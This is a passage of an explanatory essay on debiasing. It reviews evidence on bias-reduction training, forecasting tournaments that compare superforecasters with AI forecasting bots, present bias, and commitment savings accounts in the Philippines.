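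The students chose their own sessions, so the groups may have differed from the start. Trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, either because the game made them more reflective or because reflective students signed up for earlier dates. Adjusting for this test and for grades left most of the effect in place. Sellier and colleagues also compared only students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, since these should be more alike. This left only 94 students, and 48% of the trained ones chose to race, compared with 73% of the untrained ones. Differences between the three degree programmes could also have affected the result, because each held the case in its own course. If the dates differed, students whose programme held it later were more likely to have played already, and the published adjustments do not include the programme.

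It is less clear how the training worked. Trained students wrote fewer arguments for racing than untrained students (1.45 on average against 2.07), but not reliably more against it (1.23 against 1.08). If the game had taught them to look for evidence against their first idea, they should have paid more attention to temperature, which was that evidence, but they did not. Perhaps the game made them more cautious. They were less confident in their answers, although confidence did not statistically account for their choices. A second case, with data that favoured racing, would have separated the two explanations, because a student who was merely more cautious would have withdrawn from that race too.

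This was a "field" test in the sense that students did not know anyone was measuring their bias, but it was still a classroom exercise with no engine or money at stake. An article on PsyPost, a psychology news site, noted that the result came from a single field experiment and needed replication in other domains. There is little comparable evidence. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, found only 12 studies that adequately measured whether an effect lasted at least two weeks. Only one of them also tested for transfer, which the review defined strictly, as better behaviour on a different kind of task when people don't know they are being tested.

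### Courses, a question and a workshop

Longer training had passed a similar test decades earlier. In a 1986 study by Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett, interviewers telephoned students on an introductory statistics course at home for what seemed to be a survey about sport, some at the start of the course and others at the end. One question was why the best batting averages after two weeks of a baseball season are much higher than any player's average at the end. A player can be lucky over a few games, and extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports that the course increased students' use of such reasoning on two questions about sport by 0.48 and 0.42 standard deviations.

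Everyone in that comparison had chosen to take statistics, so the result can't be due to differences between students who take the course and those who don't. It could be due to spending a few more months at university. But *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review, describes a study in which statistical reasoning improved more between the first and last years of college among social science students than among humanities or natural science students. This suggests that the improvement comes from what students learn on their courses and not just from growing older.

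Bishop and colleagues' own study followed a semester-long critical thinking class. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone staying in a failing relationship because of the effort already put in, and students agreed that sunk costs, which nobody can recover, should not count. For the rest of the semester they met harder cases mixed in with other topics, and had to notice for themselves when the rule applied. On a scale from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason), their average rating of a bad argument from sunk costs fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Students on other philosophy courses stayed at about 5.5. Trained students also improved at spotting neglected alternatives, regression to the mean, and causal claims based only on correlation. They did not improve on the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the opposite result more likely, but they had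 done well on that question at the start.

A class like this might just teach students to distrust every argument, so the researchers included two reasonable ones. Trained students rated these about as highly as before. Sixteen months later, they still did much better than the other students on new questions about the four rules, by 0.83 to 1.06 standard deviations. That is a large effect, but only 28 of the 113 trained students answered the last survey. Students had also picked their own courses, one of the researchers taught the class, and there was only one question per rule, in a format the students already knew.

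A much simpler method is to tell people to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies with conflicting results. People told to be fair and objective still preferred the study that agreed with them, but this preference largely disappeared among people told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had come out the other way. The experiment had a proper comparison group, but it tested people right after they heard the instruction, so it can't show whether anyone would remember to ask the question a month later.

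The Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian non-profit, runs workshops of several days on reasoning and habits. It surveyed participants before a workshop and again about a year later, and reported improvements on several measures, including satisfaction with life. The survey had no comparison group. Suppose people tend to sign up during a bad patch, when they rate their lives at 5 out of 10 instead of their usual 6. A year later they will be back at 6 on average, even if the workshop did nothing. People who found the workshop useful may also be more likely to answer the second survey, and satisfaction with life isn't a measure of bias. The workshop may have helped, but we can't tell from this survey how much of the change it caused.

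### What 54 trials add up to

The newest meta-analysis of debiasing education gives a much smaller effect than the Sirius experiments. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and could pool results from 41 of them. Training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). This means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained students, compared with 50% if training had no effect. Even this estimate may be too high, because all the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias in their methods and there were some signs of publication bias.

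The first Sirius game's 1.68 standard deviations cannot be compared directly with this 0.26. The 1.68 is a before-and-after change in the same people, so it includes anything else that lowered their scores, while the 0.26 is a difference from people who did not have the training. The results also differ on which biases training can reduce. Swaryandini and colleagues write that representativeness, the habit behind the Linda error, seemed hard to overcome, yet in the second Sirius experiment it fell more than any other bias. Perhaps the Sirius training was better, or its test questions were closer to what it taught.

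In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an account for general readers, the reviewers report that education barely changed confirmation bias, though they still think change must be possible. The racing experiment did find an effect on this bias, but its students chose their own sessions, so it would not count as a randomised trial.

The reviewers do agree with Morewedge and colleagues about how to train people. Games did better than lectures, and overconfidence responded well to feedback. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, said in a University of Queensland press release (2025) that engaging practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is.

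Swaryandini and colleagues left open how deep the learning goes and whether it carries over to life outside the classroom. A few studies are more encouraging. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes training 1,668 pupils in 40 schools to resist causal illusions, such as crediting a useless remedy for a recovery that would have happened anyway. A follow-up with 353 pupils six months later still found an effect on a task with a different set-up and content. This is good evidence that a lesson can last and carry over to a new problem, although the researchers still set that problem.

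### Changing the procedure instead

An organisation can also change how people decide without training them. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of fuel economy labels. Over 10,000 miles, going from 16 to 20 miles per gallon saves 125 gallons (from 625 to 500), while going from 34 to 50 saves 94 (from 294 to 200). Most people think the second change saves more. A label in gallons per 100 miles would show the first change as 6.25 to 5.0 and the second as 2.9 to 2.0, so buyers could see which saves more without having to learn about the bias or remember it.

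Ruth's firm can correct her roof estimates using a reference class, a set of similar past cases with known results. If the final bills for her last twenty school roofs averaged 1.11 times her estimates, the firm can multiply her next estimate by 1.11. A £90,000 estimate becomes about £100,000, although Ruth's own bias is unchanged. Somebody still has to decide which past jobs are similar enough to count, and a manager who wants a low price can find reasons why this roof is different. Ruth might also start raising her estimates once she knows about the correction, and the same bias would then be corrected twice.

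A statistical rule replaces the judgment altogether. Morewedge and colleagues cite evidence that very simple formulas are more accurate than trained professionals at parole decisions, personnel evaluations and clinical psychological testing. A formula also removes noise, because it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. But it does not remove bias in the records used to build it. If a firm fits a hiring formula to its managers' past ratings, the formula will repeat the managers' systematic errors.

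Checklists have a more mixed record. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals that introduced a World Health Organization checklist. That was a before-and-after comparison, like the workshop survey. A larger study found no significant fall in deaths when Ontario's hospitals later adopted surgical checklists. A checklist mostly helps staff catch forgotten steps, and it can't do that if they tick the boxes without looking.

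Reviews don't show that one approach always works best. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* covers 87 studies, of which 36 used mental strategies such as considering the opposite and 33 used technological aids. Sixty of the 87 interventions were at least partly successful, but that count doesn't measure how large the effects were.

The choice between training people and changing the procedure depends mainly on whether the same decision recurs. For a decision that a firm makes every week and can check afterwards, changing the procedure is usually safer, because it works even for people who were never trained or have forgotten their training. But a changed procedure helps only with the decision it was designed for. An intelligence analyst often faces a new question with no similar cases on record and no procedure to follow, so she has to rely on what she has learned about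 testing her own ideas.

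## Forecasting tournaments: trained people and machines

In most trials of debiasing training, the researchers wrote the test questions. In a forecasting tournament, entrants instead estimate the probabilities of real events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 1 January 2012. Everyone knows the answer by that date, but it doesn't exist when entrants make their forecasts, so nobody can have taught it to them and no language model can have read it. Forecasts are judged against what happens, which leaves little room to argue about which norms of reasoning apply.

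### Scoring a probability

A forecast of 70% can be sound even if the event doesn't happen, so organisers score many forecasts together, usually with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is her average over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25.

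Suppose a cautious forecaster and an overconfident one answer the same five questions. They favor the same answer each time, and both are wrong only on the last question.

| Did it happen? | Cautious forecast | Squared error | Overconfident forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 98% | 0.0004 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 98% | 0.0004 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 2% | 0.0004 |
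| No | 70% | 0.49 | 98% | 0.9604 |
| **Average** | | **0.17** | | **0.19** |

The overconfident forecaster did better on four questions out of five but lost overall because of one bad miss. If an event's true probability is p and a forecaster says r, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first term is unavoidable, and the second is zero only if she says exactly p, so an honest forecaster has no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Both forecasters picked the right side 80% of the time, so the first term is 0.16 for each. Saying 70% adds 0.01, and saying 98% adds about 0.03.

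Five questions are far too few to rank forecasters. If each forecaster has an 80% chance of picking the right side on each question, there is a 33% chance that they get all five right, in which case the overconfident one scores best.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution, and a forecaster needs both to score well. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution means giving different probabilities to events that turn out differently. If a fifth of all events in a tournament happen, somebody who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because the forecasts don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

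### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, the agency behind the *Missing* games, started a forecasting tournament for five university-based groups. IARPA chose the questions, on subjects such as the Syrian civil war, bond yields and Arctic sea ice. One group, the Good Judgment Project, used the tournament to run experiments on its own volunteers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, which had 199 questions that stayed open for about three months on average.

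In the first year, the project randomly assigned each volunteer to one of two kinds of training or to none. It also randomly assigned them to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, to join a team of up to 25, or to trade in a prediction market, where the price of a bet on an event serves as the crowd's estimate of its probability. Mellers and colleagues left the market results for other papers. Volunteers could update their forecasts until a question closed. Their pay didn't depend on accuracy, but leaderboards showed who was doing well.

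The more successful kind of training covered probability and took about 45 minutes. It taught people to start from a reference class, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and extend past trends when a question concerned a quantity that changes over time. It also warned them against overconfidence, confirmation bias and neglect of base rates, and checked their understanding with questions. The other kind, which taught people to imagine more possible futures and to avoid predicting change too readily, also helped, but less.

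The table gives average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues added up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so these scores are twice what they would be on the scale used above, and a forecaster who always said 50% would score 0.5.

| | Alone, untrained | Alone, trained in probability | Team, untrained | Team, trained in probability | Superforecasters |
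|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.30 | – |
| Year 2 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Chang and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that, over all four years of the tournament, less than an hour of training made forecasts 6% to 11% more accurate than those of a control group. These gains are modest, but the evidence for them is better than the evidence for most debiasing training, because volunteers were randomly assigned, the questions came from outside, and the benefit lasted for months. Volunteers could reread the material during the year, so the lasting benefit doesn't show that they remembered a single lesson for that long. It is also unclear which parts of the training worked.

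The volunteers were also unusual, since all of them had a degree and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes them as above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Training didn't help on every question. One question was about deadly clashes at sea, which good forecasters had thought unlikely. It was settled in December 2011, when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on it, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

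### Teams, selection and aggregation

Working in a team helped more than training did, lowering the error by about a sixth to a fifth. Team members shared news articles and debated each other's reasons, and those who commented more tended to be more accurate. The project also taught teams, but not people working alone, how to criticise constructively and keep high standards of evidence, so the team effect includes any effect of that extra lesson.

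After the first year, the project put its 60 best forecasters, about the top 2%, into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have regressed to the mean the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers 2015) reports no such regression for two years in a row, which is good evidence of skill. The results don't show how much of the superforecasters' lead came from selection, because the project had no comparable group of top forecasters working alone. They also worked harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against about 1.6 in ordinary teams, and some of their lead must come from keeping up with the news.

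Aggregation combines forecasts after people have made them, so it can improve the group's answer without improving anybody's judgment. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists it separately from training, teamwork and talent selection. The project's best formula gave more weight to some forecasters and to newer forecasts, and pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100%.

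Pushing the average forecast further from 50% can be justified, even though it sounds like deliberate overconfidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises her probability to 70%. Their average is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49 to 9, or 84%. If both forecasters had read the same article, 70% would be right, so the size of the push should depend on how much evidence they share.

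### Less noise, and what counts as bias

The training warned people about biases, but Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found in *Bias, Information, Noise* that it mostly reduced noise. They explain the difference with an example in which forecasters estimate the chance that a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 0% after tails or 50% after heads, and her answers vary because she has information. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36%, which is bias. If she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for the first one, she again says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

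In a real tournament, nobody can see what evidence a forecaster relied on, so Satopää and colleagues estimated the three components from patterns across many questions. They treat each event as having a hidden total of evidence, Z*, and assume that it happens if Z* is positive. A forecaster has her own reading of that evidence, Z. Then

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
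- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The covariance measures how much the forecaster's reading rises and falls with the real evidence. They used these quantities to calculate how much each component contributed to the better Brier scores, based on forecasts made 30 days before the questions closed.

| Change | Fall in Brier score from less bias | From more information | From less noise |
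|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| From trained teams to superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Training may have reduced noise by teaching people to use the probability scale more consistently. Someone who knows that 95% means odds of 19 to 1 and 90% means odds of 9 to 1 is less likely to choose between them arbitrarily.

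In this model, "bias" means only a general tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low. Most groups put it too high, as the status quo changed in only about 19% of cases. Overconfidence is a bias in the ordinary sense, but much of it counts as noise here, since random errors in reading the evidence push forecasts towards 0 and 100%. A forecaster who overrates the chance of wars and underrates the chance of resignations would also look noisy rather than biased. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise term might include systematic effects that the model leaves out, so the training may well have corrected particular biases.

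Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters were somewhat overconfident at every level of confidence, and more so without training. They did worst when they claimed certainty. Forecasts of 100% were right only about 70% of the time when made early in the period a question was open, compared with about 90% when made near the end. Many people had apparently made up their minds early and never updated their forecasts. Overall, though, the volunteers were well calibrated, which Mellers and colleagues attributed partly to regular feedback from their scores.

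In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues used the same model to compare ways of combining forecasts. They found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw more information from the crowd.

### Language models on ForecastBench

Most AI forecasters, or bots, consist of one or more language models and a program that searches for news, passes it to the models and combines their answers. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters. It generates its "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes its "market" questions from forecasting platforms. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, ForecastBench converts Brier scores into an index adjusted for difficulty, on which a perfect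 forecaster scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes an earlier 2026 ranking in which superforecasters led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8 on market questions. By July that lead had gone, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Its overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from theirs (p = 0.41), as was that of entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

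The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters gave their forecasts in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different questions since then. The adjustment for difficulty is meant to correct for this, but the institute warns that it becomes less reliable with time. According to *The copier line*, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, yet they count for as much in the overall score as 521 dataset questions.

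Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, makes two stronger objections in *Not So Fast*. One is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teamwork and updating were associated with much better scores in the original tournament, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do. But it also uses the median of their answers, which removes a lot of individual noise. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. That complaint applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

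Good Judgment's other objection concerns access to crowd forecasts. When an older model, GPT-4.5, was given the market's price for an event, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Nobody has shown how far the leading systems repeat market prices. Copying would be a reasonable strategy, since *The copier line* found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than a program that repeats the market price. This is harmless for a user who only wants an accurate forecast, but it is a serious flaw in a comparison of judgment, because a copier relies on the judgment of the people who traded and does well only while other people keep forecasting.

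### The Metaculus Cup and a fairer match

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of people and AI systems had entered the Cup, a seasonal competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

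Everyone in the Cup faced the same questions, which makes it fairer than ForecastBench in that respect. But the people who enter are not necessarily the best human forecasters, and luck plays a large part. The Cup had about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that, over 50 questions, a forecaster with a certain amount of added noise still beats a perfect one 24% of the time. With hundreds of entrants, whoever comes first has almost certainly been lucky as well as good, so three places in the top five are better evidence for AI than the win.

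The Cup also awards the most points to entrants whose forecasts are the most accurate for the longest time. This gives a program that can check the news on every question at any hour an advantage over a person with a job.

Metaculus runs a better-controlled comparison, FutureEval. In spring 2026, ten of its professional forecasters (Pros) answered 99 of the questions that the bots answered, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on other questions, to avoid picking bots that were merely lucky on the 99 shared questions. In the table, a negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

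| Tournament | Bot team's average score per question | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap between the Pros and the teams of AI forecasters is now so small that chance could easily account for it (p = 0.935). The spring result had a confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros could have had a real lead of a few points, but not one close to the 20 points of a year earlier. This is the best evidence that teams of AI forecasters have caught up with skilled people on questions that resolve within a few months.

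Individual bots lag a little behind the Pros. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining bots narrows the gap, but only if the bots are good. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Averaging probably doesn't help weak bots because they make too many of the same errors.

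None of these contests gives people and machines equal time or money. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas one from the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. If both had ten minutes, the machines would surely win most of the time. Accuracy without a time limit is the fairer test for a government deciding whether to join a war, since it can wait a week, but a firm that needs a hundred forecasts by tomorrow can't use a team that takes a week to make one.

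### Are the machines overconfident?

A good tournament score doesn't show that a forecaster is well calibrated. A Brier score combines calibration with resolution, so an AI could match people's scores by finding more evidence while still being too sure of its conclusions. None of the tournament results above separate the two for the AI systems, and there is little other evidence.

A forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents sometimes misapply probability and are sometimes overconfident in their reasoning, but that people have the same faults. He thinks the agents' main advantage is speed, since a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One agent read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents to answer a single question. An agent like that may beat a better-calibrated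 person because it has more information.

*AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a study in which a model beat the human crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its answers with Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past forecasts and their results, then uses it to adjust new ones. If events that a model rated 90% likely had happened 75% of the time, Platt scaling would lower its next 90% forecast to about 75%. A model that improves this way was poorly calibrated to begin with. The researchers did not correct the crowd's forecasts in the same way, so the comparison favoured the model. But the correction takes little effort and, like the one for Ruth's roof estimates, works without changing the forecaster.

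In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus says that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This reminder is meant to prevent a mistake that most groups made in the Good Judgment Project, giving the status quo too little weight. Because all of these bots get much the same prompt, their scores can't show whether the reminder helps.

Even if AI systems score as well as people on ordinary questions, they may not do so on the questions that decision-makers most want answered. A conditional forecast estimates how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about late 2025. Newer systems may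 be better, but progress will be harder to measure, because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true.

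## A savings account that locks: weakness of will in people

A good forecast doesn't help someone who foresees which choice will turn out best and then makes another. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone does this. He argues that people who seem to choose the worse thing knowingly have misjudged it, because a nearby pleasure looks larger than a distant one, just as a nearby object does. In his view, someone who had learned to measure pleasures correctly would always choose the better one.

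Aristotle objected that Socrates' denial of weakness of will contradicts what we plainly see. He thought a person can have knowledge without using it, like a drunk man reciting verses he isn't taking in. On this account, someone may know that sweet food is bad for her, but desire keeps her from applying that knowledge to the cake in front of her. On Davidson's account, she can eat the cake while fully aware that she would do better to leave it.

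These accounts suggest different remedies. If Socrates was right, people need to get better at weighing the future, and training might help. On Davidson's account, some people already know what is best and need something that changes what they do when the time comes.

### Present bias

Economists have a simple model of Socrates' near pleasure. Present bias means giving extra weight to costs and rewards that fall now, so that people reverse their plans when the moment comes. Leaving aside any ordinary discounting of the future, the model is

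value today = today's costs and rewards + β × (all later costs and rewards)

where β is 1 for somebody without the bias and less than 1 for somebody with it.

Suppose finishing her safety report takes Ruth 6 units of effort on the day and brings her 8 units of benefit the day after. Her β is 0.7. On Tuesday both the effort and the benefit lie in the future, so finishing the report on Wednesday is worth 0.7 × (8 − 6) = 1.4, and she plans to do it. On Wednesday the effort is immediate and only the benefit is discounted, so the same task is worth 0.7 × 8 − 6 = −0.4, and she sorts photographs instead. Finishing on Thursday now looks worth 1.4, so she plans to do it then, and the same thing can happen every day. She would do the work on time only if her β were at least 6/8, or 0.75.

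If Ruth had resolved to finish the report, she is weak-willed in Holton's sense, because she has given up a resolution without good reason. Whether she is also akratic depends on which number represents her judgment, and the model doesn't specify that. If it is the −0.4, she has changed her mind and is doing what she now thinks best, but if it is the unweighted 8 − 6 = 2, she is acting against her judgment.

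The psychologist George Ainslie had earlier described a smoother pattern, hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward A that is t days away is worth A/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a person must choose between 60 on one day and 100 the day after. Ten days before the smaller reward, the two are worth 60/11 = 5.5 and 100/12 = 8.3, so she prefers the larger. On the day of the smaller reward they are worth 60 and 50, so she prefers the smaller. She changes her mind half a day before the smaller reward arrives, whereas in the β model she would change it only when that reward was immediate. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay would never change her mind.

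Ainslie also found that some pigeons will restrain themselves in advance. In a 1974 experiment, most of his birds nearly always pecked a key to get a little food immediately, even though waiting would have brought them more. But three of the ten learned to peck a different key earlier, which removed the tempting option.

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, examined 220 estimates of β from experiments in which people divide a reward or a task between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied widely between studies, and there was modest evidence that researchers had over-reported the bias. Another meta-analysis, by Cheung, Tymula and Wang, put the average β at 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, and at 0.87 overall after correcting for selective publication.

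Money may show less bias because people don't usually consume it the moment they get it. *How Soon is Now?* describes an experiment in which 494 people in Kenya received payments on their phones. Their β for money was between 0.90 and 0.92 when the earliest payment came immediately after the session, but the bias did not appear when it came at the close of the business day. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019), a study of exercise, estimated a much lower average β of 0.55. Ruth would put off a task that costs 6 if its benefit were less than about 6.5 with a β of 0.92, or less than about 10.9 with a β of 0.55.

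### The account in Mindanao

Someone who knows she will change her mind has a reason to limit her later choices, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested one with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao.

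Clients who opened the account could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, and its only special features were the limit on withdrawals and an optional locked box for coins, to which the bank kept the key. Nearly half of the clients were saving for Christmas, a birthday or another celebration, and a fifth for education.

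The economists first surveyed 1,777 existing or former clients. They asked whether each person would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and some minutes later, whether they would prefer 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5% were impatient about the near choice but more patient about the distant one, as present bias predicts. But 19.8% reversed in the opposite direction, which the economists attributed mostly to noise. If noise produces reversals in both directions equally often, most of the 27.5% could be noise too.

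Some evidence suggests that the reversals were more than that. Women who reversed in the present-biased direction were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open the account, while reversals in the other direction did not predict opening one. But the result for women was significant only at the 10% level, the figure for men was much smaller, and answers to similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict who would sign up.

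The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them (28%) opened one. A control group heard nothing from the bank. A third group had the same home visit, talk about saving and written goal, but could use only ordinary accounts. A year later, people assigned to the offer had increased their savings at the bank by an average of 411 pesos more than the control group. That is about $8, or 82% of what they had saved at the start.

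The 82% is less certain than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −70 to 890 pesos, and the difference from the group that had only the visit could easily be due to chance. A few large savers can also change an average like this a lot. The evidence is firmer for the number of people who saved more, which is less sensitive to large savers. People assigned to the offer were 10 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings at all than the control group, and 6 points more likely than the group that had only the visit.

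Most clients who opened an account did little with it. Half the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos, and only 6 of the 62 clients who had set a target amount reached it within the year. The lock stopped people from taking money out, but they still had to decide to put it in, each time giving up something they could have bought that day. Automatic transfers would have removed that decision, but only two clients chose them. Many of the others said they didn't use their ordinary accounts regularly enough.

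The same economists reported the results after 32 months in *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006). The gain had fallen to 164 pesos, or 33%, and was no longer statistically significant. Only 13% of the account holders had used the money for their stated goal. Women with present-biased answers were more likely to call themselves disciplined savers if the bank had offered them the account, although they had not saved more than other women.

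The account may have appealed to people partly because the lock also kept money from relatives. Married women who had been offered it gained more say in household decisions, and one client said she "always fought" with her husband because they couldn't withdraw the money in an emergency. A rise in savings therefore doesn't measure weakness of will alone.

### Contracts that people break

A stronger contract would require deposits as well as prevent withdrawals. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested one with another bank in Mindanao. All 913 participants made a savings plan for a large expense, such as school fees, and got an ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. Half could also sign up to pay fixed instalments every week or two. Those who signed up chose the size of the penalty they would pay to charity if they failed. A quarter of the participants could open a locked account like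 the Green Bank's, and the rest had only the plan and the ordinary account.

By each person's goal date, the offer of the instalment contract had raised average savings by 429 pesos, about three times the 148 pesos from the locked account. But 55% of those who signed the contract broke it and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Of those with the locked account, 79% never made another deposit.

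Most clients either stopped straight after the opening deposit or finished the whole plan. Bad luck, such as illness or a lost job, doesn't explain this pattern well, because it would have hit people at different points in their plans. John thinks many clients chose penalties that were too small because they knew they had weak self-control but underestimated how weak it was.

For example, with a β of 0.7, writing the report is worth −0.4 to Ruth on the day, so she will write it if the penalty for skipping it is at least 0.4. But she chooses the smallest penalty she thinks will work, based on what she believes her β to be.

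| β she believes she has | Penalty she chooses | Does she write the report? | Gain or loss, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 (correct) | 0.40 | Yes | +2.00 |
| 0.72 | 0.24 | No | −0.24 |
| 0.74 | 0.08 | No | −0.08 |
| 0.80 | None | No | 0 |

Someone who slightly misjudges her own self-control does worse than someone who doesn't realize she needs a contract at all. The closer her belief is to the truth, the more she loses, unless it is exactly right.

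In John's model, people who understand their bias may also have good reason not to sign. If Ruth's β were 0.3, she would need a penalty of 3.6. With a 40% chance that illness would keep her from working, she could expect to gain 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from the report and lose 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.44 in penalties, so she would be right to refuse. The data fit this. Among people with similar reversals in their answers, those who seemed more aware of their problem were less likely to sign. If they did sign, they chose larger penalties and broke the contract less often.

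John also collected results from earlier studies. The table shows some of them alongside the two Philippine savings products.

| Commitment | Accepted the offer | Kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| Locked account with a target amount | 28% (either kind of lock) | 10% reached the target in a year |
| Savings instalments with a penalty | 27% | 45% finished the plan |
| Savings lost unless the client stops smoking | 11% | 34% passed a test after six months |
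| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | about 14% | 34% went at least once |
| Money lost after 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% |
| Half of a day's pay lost for missing a self-set work target | 36% | 97% |

According to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, more than half of those who sign up typically fail. The data-entry workers in the last row are an exception, perhaps because their employer set a large penalty and they chose cautious targets.

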